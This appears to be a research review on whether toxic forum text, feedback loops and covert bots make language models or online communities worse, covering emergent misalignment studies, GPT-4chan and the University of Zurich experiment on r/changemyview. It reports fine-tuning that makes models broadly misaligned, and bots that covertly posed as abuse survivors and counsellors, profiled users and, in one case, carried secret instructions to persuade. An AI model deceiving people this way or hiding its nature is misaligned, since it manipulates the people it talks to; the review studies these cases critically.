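One explanation for emergent misalignment makes toxic text look especially dangerous. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and it became broadly misaligned. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a program that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From its 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active after the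 fine-tuning and steered GPT-4o with each.

The researchers named the feature that controlled misalignment most strongly "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to an unmodified GPT-4o made the model answer like a cartoonish villain, and subtracting it from misaligned models made harmful answers rarer. Several of the other influential features were related to sarcasm.

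Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate the nasty ones, including their other behaviour. Forums like /pol/ are full of toxic and sarcastic speech, so training on them might have the same effect.

So far, the evidence on human-written text doesn't support that. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written material, including insecure code from real projects, wrong answers to mathematics problems and low-quality questions and answers. As long as the models remained coherent, under 1% of their answers were misaligned. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign the model that had learned from insecure code. But none of the human datasets came from a hate forum.

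#### Web pages and question-and-answer pairs

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features that induced misalignment in four open models, then searched a million web pages for the text that activated those features most. The pages came from Common Crawl, a general archive of the web, and covered 24 topics. The top results were mostly blogs and opinion posts, along with fan pages about fictional characters. Many pages were sarcastic or mocking, and recurring subjects included villains, domination and abuse. The experiment therefore examined dark and scornful writing from across the web, not specifically posts from a hateful community.

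For three of the features, the researchers then made two kinds of fine-tuning data, each with 1,000 question-answer pairs. In the human version, a language model wrote a question for each page, and the lightly cleaned page served as the answer. In the synthetic version, GPT-4o-mini used the page only as inspiration for a new question and answer.

The human version did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6% of answers, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Some other models gave mostly incoherent answers. The synthetic version produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 10.8%, with 5% of answers incoherent. The subject matter also contributed, since synthetic pairs based on random web pages had a weaker effect. In Gemma 3 27B, for example, they led to 4.0% misaligned answers, compared with 10.4% for pairs based on the selected pages.

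The human version also had a question before each text, so adding a question isn't enough. A web page may not read enough like an assistant's answer, or model-written text may have some other property that matters. Vetter and colleagues could not separate these possibilities. One interpretation they offer is that the synthetic answers attach a character from pretraining to the assistant's role.

If so, training on raw /pol/ threads should be a poor way to corrupt an assistant in general, because a thread doesn't resemble a helpful answer. GPT-J also had no assistant role to corrupt. Assistant Pepe, which answers questions in the style of 4chan, comes closer to the risky case, depending on how its maker prepared the data.

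#### Doubts about the explanation and the tests

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that harmful behaviour spreads mainly to questions that resemble the fine-tuning data, and rejects the idea of an evil character. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers were more harmful when the question was closer to the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. On this view, a model trained on /pol/ should be most harmful in conversations that resemble /pol/ threads. The format of the training data also made a large difference, which agrees with Vetter and colleagues.

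*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared after the models had already learned the task, so stopping training early can prevent it. But careful pretraining may offer little protection if someone keeps fine-tuning the model. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), four models with different pretraining all became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. A model that had become easier to steer through training on some 4chan text could also become misaligned this way.

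Harmless-looking social media text can also make a model less safe. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, trained four models further on tweets, comparing short, popular tweets with a control set of long tweets that had got no reaction. Llama 3 8B scored 88.8 out of 100 for the risk of following harmful instructions after the popular tweets, and 68.0 after the long ones. Its psychopathy score on a personality questionnaire was 2.2 before any training on tweets, 39.7 after the long tweets and 75.7 after the popular ones. Because the long tweets also raised the psychopathy score, the whole increase after the popular tweets can't be attributed to their being short and popular.

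Coarse language makes the tests less reliable. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* reports that fine-tuning on swearing produced a distinct misaligned character, but also that language models used as graders marked down profane answers even when told to ignore the tone. A model trained on 4chan could therefore look more harmful than its advice is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a single misalignment rate can cover quite different behaviours, and that a model that has only become less capable can be hard to tell from a misaligned one.

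Yotsuba's results are the closest thing to a direct test of /pol/ text. The model favoured stereotyped sentences in 68.9% of cases, compared with 66.5% for its base model. It did 1.8 points worse on a second test of bias and 1.2 points better on a test of moral judgement. These are small changes for so much hateful text, but a model can pass a multiple-choice test and still give harmful advice in conversation. To test for that, researchers would have to fine-tune one assistant on /pol/ threads and another on the same amount of ordinary forum text, then ask both the same everyday questions.

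## Theory and simulation: when a feedback loop makes a community worse

In these experiments, researchers chose the training text, and it stayed the same. On a live forum, a feedback loop could make a community worse over time in two ways. In the loop through people, members read the bot's posts and start to write differently, and the bot then reads or learns from what they write. In the loop through data, the bot's posts enter the next model's training text. The data loop can run even if no member changes how they write, but it stops when nobody trains a new model.

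### A worked example

A small equation can combine the two loops. It is only an illustration, and some of its inputs are guesses. Let x(t) be the average toxicity score of a forum's posts in round t. In the next round, the average is

x(t+1) = (1 − b)[h + a(x(t) − h)] + b·g·x(t)

- b is the share of posts that the bot writes.
- h is the average score of people's posts when there is no bot.
- a is how far people follow what they read, from 0 (they ignore it) to 1 (they match it).
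- g is the toxicity of the bot's posts divided by the toxicity of its training text.

The first product is what people write, and the second is what the bot writes, having just been retrained on the previous round's posts.

For /pol/, h is about 0.35, because the posts that Si and colleagues gave to their chatbots averaged 0.346. Let b be 0.1, which is close to the share Kilcher claimed his bots reached on their busiest day. Let a be 0.5, which is a guess.

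If g is 1, the bot is exactly as toxic as the forum it learned from, so it can add many abusive posts without raising the forum's average toxicity. People's posts and the bot's posts both average 0.35, so the mixture does too, even if the bot writes half of it.

If g is 1.2, the bot's first posts average 0.42 and lift the forum to 0.357. People respond to that, the bot learns from the result, and the next round's average is 0.361. The increases get smaller, and the average settles near 0.366. In general, the resting point is

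x* = (1 − a)(1 − b)h / (1 − (1 − b)a − bg)

With g at 0.77, the same formula gives 0.333, so the bot makes the forum slightly milder.

Switching off one loop at a time shows how much each contributes. The table gives the resting point when g is 1.2. In the rows without the data loop, the bot trains only once, on the forum's old posts. In the rows without the loop through people, a is 0.

| Active loops | Bot writes 10% of posts | Bot writes 50% of posts |
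|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.357 | 0.385 |
| Data only | 0.358 | 0.438 |
| People only | 0.363 | 0.397 |
| Both | 0.366 | 0.583 |

Retraining hardly matters when the bot writes a tenth of the posts, and most of the extra rise comes from people's reactions. When the bot writes half, retraining matters more than those reactions, and the two loops together have a far larger effect than either alone.

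Once (1 − b)a + bg reaches 1, the average has no stable resting point and climbs every round until it reaches the top of the scale, where the equation no longer applies. With a at 0.5, a bot that writes 10% of the posts would need a g of 5.5 to cause this, which is hardly realistic, but a bot that writes half of them would need only 1.5.

The equation assumes both loops run on the same timescale, although people can react within minutes and retraining may take years. It also keeps h fixed, but if hostile posts drive the milder members away, h rises and the forum gets worse even with a perfectly faithful bot. Because the equation tracks an average, it doesn't capture the harm to one person whom a bot threatens by name.

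### Whether bots are more toxic than their training text

The direction of the change depends on g. The most direct measurement is old and comes from Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) had Gopher write 25,000 texts without a prompt and scored their toxicity with Perspective. The texts averaged 0.075, against 0.098 for the training text, which makes g about 0.77. Only 0.4% of Gopher's texts scored above 0.5, compared with 0.8% of the training text. Five smaller models trained on the same data averaged between 0.072 and 0.079, so size made little difference.

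Gopher was trained on mostly mild text, which may partly explain the result. The researchers used top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens. For a model trained on mild text, these often include abusive words. Such words are common on /pol/, so a bot trained there could have a higher g than Gopher with the same settings.

A forum bot also writes in reply to something. Gopher's continuations became more toxic as the prompts did, and larger models matched the prompts' toxicity more closely, but on average the continuations were almost always less toxic than the prompts. The two small chatbots that Si and colleagues tested were a little over half as toxic as the /pol/ posts they answered. These results compare a response with the text before it, so they aren't quite g, but they also suggest that bots dampen the toxicity they read.

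More recently, *Unmasking the Imposters* (2024), a study of machine-written tweets, found that human tweets were more toxic than the output of most models with built-in moderation, while some "uncensored" models came close to the human level. That would put g anywhere from well below 1 to about 1.

*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) found that some models can write toxic replies more often than the people they imitate. The researchers had six models imitate 1,186 people who had argued about the 2024 US presidential election on X, and compared the models' replies with what those people had written in answer to the same tweets. About 5% of the human replies scored above 0.6 on Perspective. Models that were given only a person's political leaning wrote few replies that toxic. When the models were given the person's profile and 30 of their tweets,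 Google's Gemini and Gemma wrote such replies more often than the people did.

Nudo and colleagues also ranked each reply against the 30 tweets the model had been given. For most models, the replies tended to rank in the more toxic half, and many replies from Google's models were at least as toxic as the most toxic tweet. Ranks don't translate directly into g, though. Most people's tweets are mild and a few are very toxic, so a reply can rank above the middle of the set and still be less toxic than the set's average.

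Whether the same model's replies are milder or harsher than people's can thus depend on the text in its prompt. An operator who puts a forum's posts into the prompt may get a higher g than one who only describes the forum.

Models also still imitate human toxicity imperfectly. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, tested nine models on replies from X, Bluesky and Reddit. Even after the researchers improved the imitations with examples, background and further training, a classifier could tell them from human replies 70% to 80% of the time. Toxicity was one of the most useful clues, and on X and Reddit it became more important after the improvements. So g is unlikely to be exactly 1, but the importance of toxicity to the classifier doesn't show whether the models' replies or the human ones were more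 toxic.

Nobody has published a value of g for GPT-4chan. Kilcher could calculate one from his logs by scoring the bots' posts and the archive with the same classifier.

### Stable is not the same as good

The general theory of such loops is called performative prediction. A prediction is performative if making it changes the thing it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a traffic forecast that affects where people drive. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which a developer fits a model to the current data and then releases it, which changes the data.

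Let D(θ) be the text a forum produces after somebody releases the model θ there. A model θ* is stable if it is the best fit to D(θ*), so retraining on the text the forum produces after its release would return the same model. *Performative Prediction* therefore treats repeated retraining, which developers had often seen as a nuisance, as a natural way to reach a stable model.

A feedback loop can settle at a stable point that is bad for the community. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) distinguishes a stable model from an optimal one, which has the lowest error on the data that its own release produces. Even the optimal model is judged only on how well it predicts. A bot could predict a board's posts very well because it had helped make them uniformly hostile, and the theory would not count that as a failure. In the worked example, the loop is stable at 0.366, but the forum is worse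 there.

A later review with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), reports proofs that retraining settles down if a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data. For generative models, the condition is that a small enough share of the new training data comes from earlier models. The requirement that (1 − b)a + bg stay below 1 is a simple case of such a condition.

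### Training on a bot's own posts

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied the loop through data in more detail. In each round of their setup, people add m new examples to a growing dataset, the current model adds k, and the developer trains a new model on everything collected so far. The researchers track some bias in the model's output, such as the share of toxic sentences. If training never moves that share by more than δ away from its level in the training data, the total drift from the human level can't exceed

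((m + k) / m) × δ

The limit is five times δ when the model writes 80% of the new examples and twice δ when it writes half. It holds for any number of rounds because fresh human examples keep pulling the data back. The worked example agrees when people ignore the bot. The bot's posts then settle (g − 1)x*/(1 − b) above h, where (g − 1)x* is the error in a single round and 1/(1 − b) equals (m + k)/m.

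The size of δ depends partly on how a model chooses its answers. Suppose two-thirds of the people in a set of pictures are nurses and one-third are doctors, and nobody can tell which from the picture. A model that always gives the most likely answer labels everyone a nurse, so the next dataset contains a higher share of nurses. A model that picks at random in proportion to the probabilities labels people as nurses two-thirds of the time, so the proportions stay the same.

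Taori and Hashimoto tested this on language with GPT-2. They started with 20,000 sentences from RealToxicityPrompts and added 5,000 per round, 4,000 of them completed by the model. After 13 rounds, the model had completed about 61% of the sentences in the training set. The Detoxify classifier rated 23% of the original human sentences as toxic, but only 14.5% of the first model's completions. With random sampling, the model's figure was still 14.5% after the last round. With beam search, which looks for the most probable text, it fell to 11.5%.

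Even with a large share of machine-written text, this loop reduced toxicity or left it unchanged. Toxic sentences were a minority in the data, and a method that favours likely text tends to drop less common text. Si and colleagues also used beam search, which may be one reason their chatbots' replies were so mild. On a thread where abuse is the most likely reply, the same method could increase toxicity.

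Other biases did grow. With beam search, the average number of quotation marks in a completion rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the formula's limit, probably because δ was not really bounded there. In a separate experiment, a model labelled pictures of activities. About 70% of the people in them were women, but the first model used the label "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% with 80% machine-labelled pictures, and to 95% even when people labelled half of the new pictures. A loop can therefore get much worse when the first model already exaggerates a bias, as a forum bot with a g well above 1 would.

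In all these tests, the human examples came from a fixed collection, so people could not react to the model. This corresponds to a = 0 in the worked example.

### Model collapse and the value of old posts

A data loop can also degrade a model without making it more hateful. *Context Collapse* (2026) defines model collapse as a process in which models trained on their own output gradually forget the real data they started from. They lose rare kinds of text first, which might be abuse on a mild forum or friendly answers on a hostile one, so collapse could either raise or lower toxicity.

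Keeping the original data makes a large difference. Suppose a developer estimates the average length of a forum's posts from a sample of real ones, and call the variance of that estimate 1. The developer then generates an equally large sample from the estimate, discards the real posts and estimates again. The new sampling error adds to the old one, so the variance rises to 2. Each repetition adds another 1, so the variance grows without limit.

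If the developer keeps every batch, the second one makes up only half of the pool. Its error counts half as much and adds (1/2)² to the variance. The third batch adds (1/3)², and the total never exceeds

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) is named after this limit and argues that it applies to many kinds of statistical model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) also concludes that accumulating real and synthetic data prevents collapse. Some earlier researchers had thought that accumulating data only delayed the damage.

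Other results are less encouraging. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves that, in the models it studies, mixing in real data generally does not fix model collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. It also finds that larger models degrade more when the synthetic text differs a lot from the real text. According to *Context Collapse*, as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

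The two sides partly mean different things by "collapse", and *Position* (2025) tries to clarify the term. One side means that errors grow without limit, and the other means that the model ends up worse than it would have been with real data alone. In the example above, the variance of 1.64 is bounded but never returns to 1, so it counts as collapse only under the second definition. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) adds that avoiding collapse depends on the assumptions. Under standard ones, a model can avoid it even as the share of real data approaches zero, but the paper also constructs artificial cases in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

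These results suggest that a forum's old archives are valuable training data. 4chan deletes its threads, so a developer who collects /pol/ afresh gets only recent posts, including any that bots wrote. A developer who adds new posts to the archive published by Papasavva and colleagues also has more than 100 million posts from before GPT-4chan. As long as people still write most of the forum's posts, both developers are much better off than one who discards the real posts.

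GPT-4chan's posts would make up about 0.02% of the /pol/ archive. With b that small and g at 1.2, the worked example's resting point is 0.35003, too small a change to detect. The bots' share is also below the 0.1% that *Context Collapse* mentions, although at 15,000 posts a day they would have reached 0.1% in nine days. GPT-4chan is therefore very unlikely to have damaged later models through the data loop. This conclusion doesn't extend to the loop through people, because the bots wrote a far larger share of what users read while they were active.

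### Simulated forums

Researchers can also simulate a whole forum with language-model agents. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) simulated the technology board of Voat, a defunct Reddit-like site that attracted many far-right users. They ran the simulation 30 times, for 30 simulated days each, and compared the results with 30 months of real activity on the board.

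The agents used Dolphin Mistral 24B, an uncensored model, because ordinary assistants are too polite to simulate a hostile forum. Each agent had an age, interests, a right-of-centre political leaning and an instruction about how toxic to be. Agents chose whether to post, comment, read, search or share a link from the real board. The site showed them popular recent posts first, as many real sites do.

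The simulated board had about as many users and threads as the real one, but its posts were more toxic. They averaged 0.143 on a classifier trained on ToxiGen, against 0.119 for the real posts, a ratio of 1.2. The worked example uses this ratio for g, but it is only a stand-in because the researchers had not trained the model on Voat.

The average combines two opposite errors. The agents' opening posts scored 0.116, almost four times the real figure of 0.031, while their comments averaged 0.161, below the real average of about 0.2. A bot like this would start more hostile threads than people do but reply more mildly.

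Tomašević and colleagues also checked whether hostility built up within a thread, as it would if each agent answered abuse with worse abuse. Posts deeper in a thread were slightly more toxic, but the difference was no larger than when the researchers shuffled the comments' positions. The difference arose because comments at any depth were more toxic than opening posts. This is fairly weak evidence against a run-time loop among the agents, because an agent had no memory and read at most three earlier items in a thread, so hostility had little chance to accumulate.

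Much of the toxicity came from the agents' instructions. In a separate set of 10-day runs, giving the agents neutral characters cut average toxicity by 47%. The simulation therefore can't show how toxic a community of bots would become if nobody told any of them to be unpleasant.

The simulation also lacked the real board's most active users. On Voat, the top 1% of users typically started 30% of the threads, compared with 5% in the simulation. A few such users can set the tone of a small forum, and a bot that posts once a minute is an extreme case. Voat's rougher boards might also behave differently. *Is it a Qoincidence?* (2020) found that 39.9% of the posts on four of Voat's general discussion boards scored above 0.5 on Perspective, about the same as on /pol/.

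### What remains untested on a real forum

None of these studies ran either loop on a forum with human members. Taori and Hashimoto retrained their models, but the human text they used never changed. Tomašević and colleagues let agents respond to each other, but without people or retraining. Nudo and colleagues compared single replies.

A researcher could test the data loop by training one model on a full forum archive and another on an equal amount of its human posts alone. This would require an archive that identifies every bot post. Kilcher's logs could supply those labels, as well as b and g, for a few days of /pol/, but they could not supply a. To estimate how far people followed the bots, a researcher would have to compare threads where the bots posted with similar threads where they didn't. That comparison could be biased, because the bots may have posted in threads that were already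 more hostile.

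## Experiments and observation: what covert bots do to people in a forum

The worked example of a feedback loop used 0.5 as a guess for how far people follow what they read. Kilcher's defence of GPT-4chan amounts to claiming that the true value on /pol/ is close to zero. His critics thought the bots must have had some effect on their readers. Neither side had measurements from the board. But researchers have tested elsewhere whether hostile posts change how people write, and one team secretly ran bots on a human forum and recorded the response.

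### The argument over GPT-4chan's harm

Kilcher argued that /pol/ users expect both bots and abuse, so his bots had done little more than puzzle them. The Gradient collected the replies. Roman Ring, a research engineer at DeepMind, wrote that the bots had "self-evidently" strengthened the board's echo chamber and might have pushed somebody over the edge. Anna Rogers compared the posts to passive smoking, because damage to mental health builds up over many small exposures. Kurenkov accepted that the bots wrote the sort of thing /pol/ users write anyway, but thought they still had some effect, even if small, because they reinforced the board's views.

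People can expect abuse and still be affected by it, so Kilcher's premise doesn't establish his conclusion. But Ring writes "self-evidently" where evidence is needed. For someone who has just read nine hateful posts, a tenth may do as much damage as the first or almost none. Kilcher also had hardened regulars in mind. In a tweet that Mellor quotes, Oakden-Rayner objected that anyone can read the forum and that many users are under age or belong to the groups the bots insulted. She gave no figures, but we could learn little about those readers from the reactions of regulars.

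Kilcher also asked for "an actual, concrete instance" of harm and complained that Oakden-Rayner had twice ignored the request. Jonathan Mannhart replied on Twitter that a polluter could just as well ask for one case of lung cancer caused by his smoke. Kurenkov compared Kilcher to someone who releases a kit for making malware and, a few days later, calls it harmless because nobody has reported an attack.

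These replies explain why the lack of a documented case proves little. Kilcher asked for one on 6 June 2022, three days after revealing the bots. The readers were anonymous, and 4chan would already have deleted the threads. But the smoking analogy isn't evidence of harm either. Researchers know smoke causes cancer because they have compared large groups of people who breathed different amounts of it, and the critics cited no such comparison for hateful posts.

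Kilcher added the condition that the harm had to be one that GPT-2, GPT-J or even a regex (a simple rule for matching text) could not have caused. This is a reasonable argument for publishing the model, since anyone determined to build a hateful bot had other tools. It doesn't excuse the posting, because a post that hurts a reader does so whatever program wrote it. Kilcher conceded that releasing information always has some effect but doubted that the effect was significant here. He had kept the posting code to himself, and even 4chan had blocked him. Kurenkov answered that releasing the model still saved imitators several steps.

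After the exchange, Oakden-Rayner received transphobic and other hateful messages, which are well documented and which Kilcher condemned. People sent them because of the public quarrel, so they don't show how the bots affected readers of /pol/.

None of the published accounts of the case includes a measurement of /pol/ before and after the bots. Someone could probably still make one, since at least one archive of the board covers 2014 to 2025, but they would have to remove the bots' own posts and allow for whatever was in the news that week.

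### Whether hostile comments make other people hostile

*Anyone Can Become a Troll* (Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 667 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Each participant took a quiz and then joined an online discussion. Some got an easy quiz, while others got a very hard one and learned they had done worse than average, which put them in a bad mood.

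Everyone then read an article arguing that women should vote for Hillary Clinton. Some participants saw three mild comments below it, and others saw three inflammatory ones. Everyone had to write at least one comment. The researchers ran 32 separate copies of the discussion so that one hostile person could not skew the whole result. Two experts, who didn't know which version a post came from, then judged which of the 791 posts were trolling.

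| First three comments | Trolling after the easy quiz | Trolling after the hard quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 35% | 49% |
| Inflammatory | 47% | 68% |

The paper's text swaps the 47% and 49%, but its statistical model agrees with the table. In that model, inflammatory comments raised the odds of trolling by 68% and a bad mood raised them by 89%. The study counted sarcasm and off-topic remarks as trolling, as well as insults, which helps explain why even the calmest group had a rate of 35%.

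Cheng and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 16.5 million comments on CNN.com from December 2012 to August 2013, using readers' reports of abuse ("flags") as a sign of trolling. They matched discussions by topic, weekday and length. When readers had flagged the opening post, they flagged 3.1% of later posts by other people, compared with 1.7% when they hadn't flagged it. When they had flagged the first three posts, the figure was 7.1%. The researchers excluded posts by anyone who had already had a post flagged or deleted, so habitual trolls can't account for these percentages.

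The effect also seemed to carry over weakly to other discussions. Users who had never been flagged, but had taken part in a thread where someone else was, wrote a flagged post in their next discussion 2.2% of the time, compared with 1.7% for similar users from threads without flags.

The CNN figures most useful for the argument about /pol/ concern threads that were already hostile. When none of a thread's first four posts had been flagged, the fifth post, if written by a newcomer, was flagged 2% of the time. This rose to 7% when one of the four had been flagged and 49% when all four had. If the earlier posts caused the increase, readers were not getting used to abuse in the way Kilcher's defence requires. But some of the increase must come from the subject, because four flagged posts in a row usually mean that people are discussing something inflammatory.

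The experiment compared a mild discussion with a hostile one. A bot like GPT-4chan would make that kind of difference on an ordinary forum, but readers of /pol/ would have seen hostile posts without it. Because the bot imitates the board, it increases the number of hostile posts there more than their share. The results therefore support the case against releasing the bot elsewhere more than they show that it changed /pol/.

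### Experiments that hide offensive posts

Researchers can also test the effect of hostile posts by removing them. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, report two trials on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours who join under their real names. Each trial had 100,000 members, half with a filter and half without.

In the 2022 trial, the filter hid comments only after another member had reported them, by which time many people had read them. Views of offensive comments fell by just 12%. The second trial started in November 2023, and its filter scored posts and comments with Perspective API as soon as members wrote them. It kept anything that scored 0.7 or more out of the newsfeed, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. The filter did not significantly change how often members visited, how much they wrote or how much offensive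 content they wrote themselves in either trial.

Nextdoor had little offensive content to hide, so this result is weaker evidence against Cheng and colleagues, and for Kilcher, than it first appears. In the second trial, members without the filter viewed an average of about 148 posts, of which 0.085 were offensive, or roughly one in 1,700. Removing nearly all of those hardly changed what people read. The average toxicity of the comments members saw fell by 4.8% with the filter and by 2.6% without it. By contrast, GPT-4chan's bots wrote about a tenth of a day's posts on their forum.

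Members also wrote so few offensive comments that a change would have been hard to detect. Grüning and Katsaros calculate that the trials could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 standard deviations. In the second trial, an effect of that size was about half the average number of offensive comments written, so the filter could have prevented many of them without producing a significant result.

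The filter also hid posts only from individual members. A member's neighbours could still see an offensive post and then post angrily in other threads, which the member would read. If hostility spreads mostly in this way, hiding posts from scattered individuals won't stop it. A trial that filtered posts for whole neighbourhoods and left others unfiltered would be a better test.

People's earlier habits may matter too. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a large experiment that raised the toxic share of posts seen by users who had previously seen the least toxic content and lowered it for those who had seen the most. The total number of posts people viewed changed more in the second group. An average over all users can therefore hide the response of people accustomed to toxic content, as most /pol/ regulars are. Grüning and Katsaros found no such differences on Nextdoor, but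 few of its members can have been used to anything like /pol/.

Researchers could test the effects of a hostile bot's posts without putting them on a public forum. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), volunteers installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts in their own view of Facebook, X or Reddit. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, 9,386 kept it for at least a week. With volunteers' agreement, the same tool could add the bot's posts to their feeds and record what they wrote afterwards.

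### People who stop writing

Participants in the trolling experiment had to comment, but forum users can stay silent. *How online toxicity silences the majority and fuels power users* (Petrova, 2026) describes a four-week field experiment on political discussion on Reddit. People who perceived the discussions as hostile mostly kept quiet, but the most active participants wrote more when they perceived hostility. According to Actu Alt Plus's *189 participants sur 520 n'ont rien écrit* (2026), 189 of the 520 participants wrote nothing.

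Reactions like these would raise the human average that the worked example held fixed, even if no one's posts became more hostile. But the result concerns participants' perceptions of hostility, and people who already dislike arguing may perceive more of it.

Threads can also become more negative without people copying each other. Hongkai Mao and Joshua Conrad Jackson analysed a very large number of Reddit comments and concluded that people want to say something distinctive, which is easier with a negative remark. Petrova (2026), in *Reddit analysis provides new insight into why online groups become more negative*, reports that threads therefore become more negative as they grow. This could account for part of the CNN pattern. It would also mean that a bot could make a thread more negative just by making it longer, even with polite posts, though nobody has shown that bots do this.

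### The University of Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich secretly ran bots on r/changemyview. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a symbol called a delta to replies that change their mind. The forum has nearly four million members and extensive rules to keep discussion civil, so it is not a toxic community. The experiment is still relevant to GPT-4chan because one version of the bot had learned from the forum's own posts, and deltas recorded how readers reacted, which Kilcher never measured.

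#### How the bots worked

The team's anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), explains the procedure. A program first dropped any post that required knowledge of events after 2023. It then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions:

- In the generic condition, language models got only the post's title and text.
- In the personalised condition, they also got the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leaning, as guessed by another model from the author's last 100 posts and comments.
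- In the community-aligned condition, the reply came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on earlier comments that had won deltas.

The program generated 16 replies to every post, and a language model chose the best in a knockout tournament. One of the team's accounts posted the winner after a delay of ten minutes to three hours. The team said a researcher had checked each comment for harmful content.

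#### What the draft reported

| Condition | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Ordinary human comments | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The researchers randomly assigned each post a type of bot, so the first three rows are a fair comparison. Profiling the people who wrote the posts made no clear difference, although it was one of the most intrusive parts of the study. The bot trained to write like the forum's successful members did worst of the three. This is weak evidence against imitation as a method of persuasion, because the other conditions also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, which may have written better arguments.

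The comparison with humans is much less reliable, because the team did not assign posts to human writers at random. People answered whatever posts they liked and usually wrote one reply, whereas each bot comment was the best of 16. The draft also covers only 478 of the 1,061 posts the bots answered, because the team discarded any that somebody later deleted. If unpersuaded authors deleted their posts more often than persuaded ones, the bots' reported success rates are too high. The team did check that speed of reply didn't explain the gap.

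A better design would have had people write replies to a random share of the same posts. It would also have included openly labelled AI comments, because without them nobody can tell how much the concealment contributed. A delta records only what a post's author was willing to concede at the time, and the team did not ask anyone weeks later whether they still held the new view.

Published counts of the bots' comments differ. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a success rate of 7.7%, which is lower than any rate in the draft but still nearly three times the human figure. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses a released archive of 1,532 comments by 33 accounts. The archive includes posts from five subreddits, so some of the extra comments may not have been part of the experiment itself.

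#### What the bots claimed to be

According to the moderators' announcement, CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), the bots' invented personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. One comment told a detailed, made-up story of being abused at 15 by a 22-year-old woman.

Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the archived bot comments. It labeled 42.9% as making a first-person claim to some identity and 64.7% as appealing to personal experience, all of it fabricated. Nearly all the comments contained some claim to authority, whereas earlier studies of the forum found none in most human counter-arguments. Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare bots and people within the same threads, so differences in topic may explain part of the gap.

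The profiling prompt also falsely stated that users had "provided informed consent" and told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy. 404 Media quotes the prompt in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

#### The complaint and the response

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators filed an ethics complaint with the university and made the matter public on 26 April.

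Their objection was partly about harm to individuals and partly about the forum itself, which they called "a decidedly human space". They also accused the team of switching from arguments based on values, which the ethics commission had approved, to personalised ones without consulting it again. They wanted the university to advise against publication, apologise publicly, review how the study had been approved and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum, without involving unwitting users.

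The university's ethics commission replied that it had formally warned the principal investigator and would review such studies more strictly. It couldn't forbid publication, and it defended the project's "important insights" and called the risks minimal. The university also told 404 Media that the committee had given the team non-binding advice beforehand to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully.

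Reddit responded more harshly. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company had banned all the accounts and was preparing formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. Dominika Blonski, Zurich's data protection commissioner, told SWI swissinfo.ch that she was concerned about the apparent profiling of users but had not opened a formal investigation at that point.

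The dispute repeats the one over GPT-4chan, with better evidence about the bots but little more about the harm. The researchers argued that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions", according to an article in the AI Incident Database. That is at least doubtful, because the moderators' list includes a comment blaming members of a religious group for hundreds of deaths. The more serious complaint is that the bots deceived people. People discussed abuse with a bot they took to be a survivor, which was a deception even if the bot's arguments were entirely reasonable.

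### How much covert persuasion achieves

The Zurich bots argued with people who had asked someone to change their minds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a longer experiment, suggests that covert persuasion has much less effect on people who haven't asked to be persuaded. It gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use, and some of the chatbots had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally.

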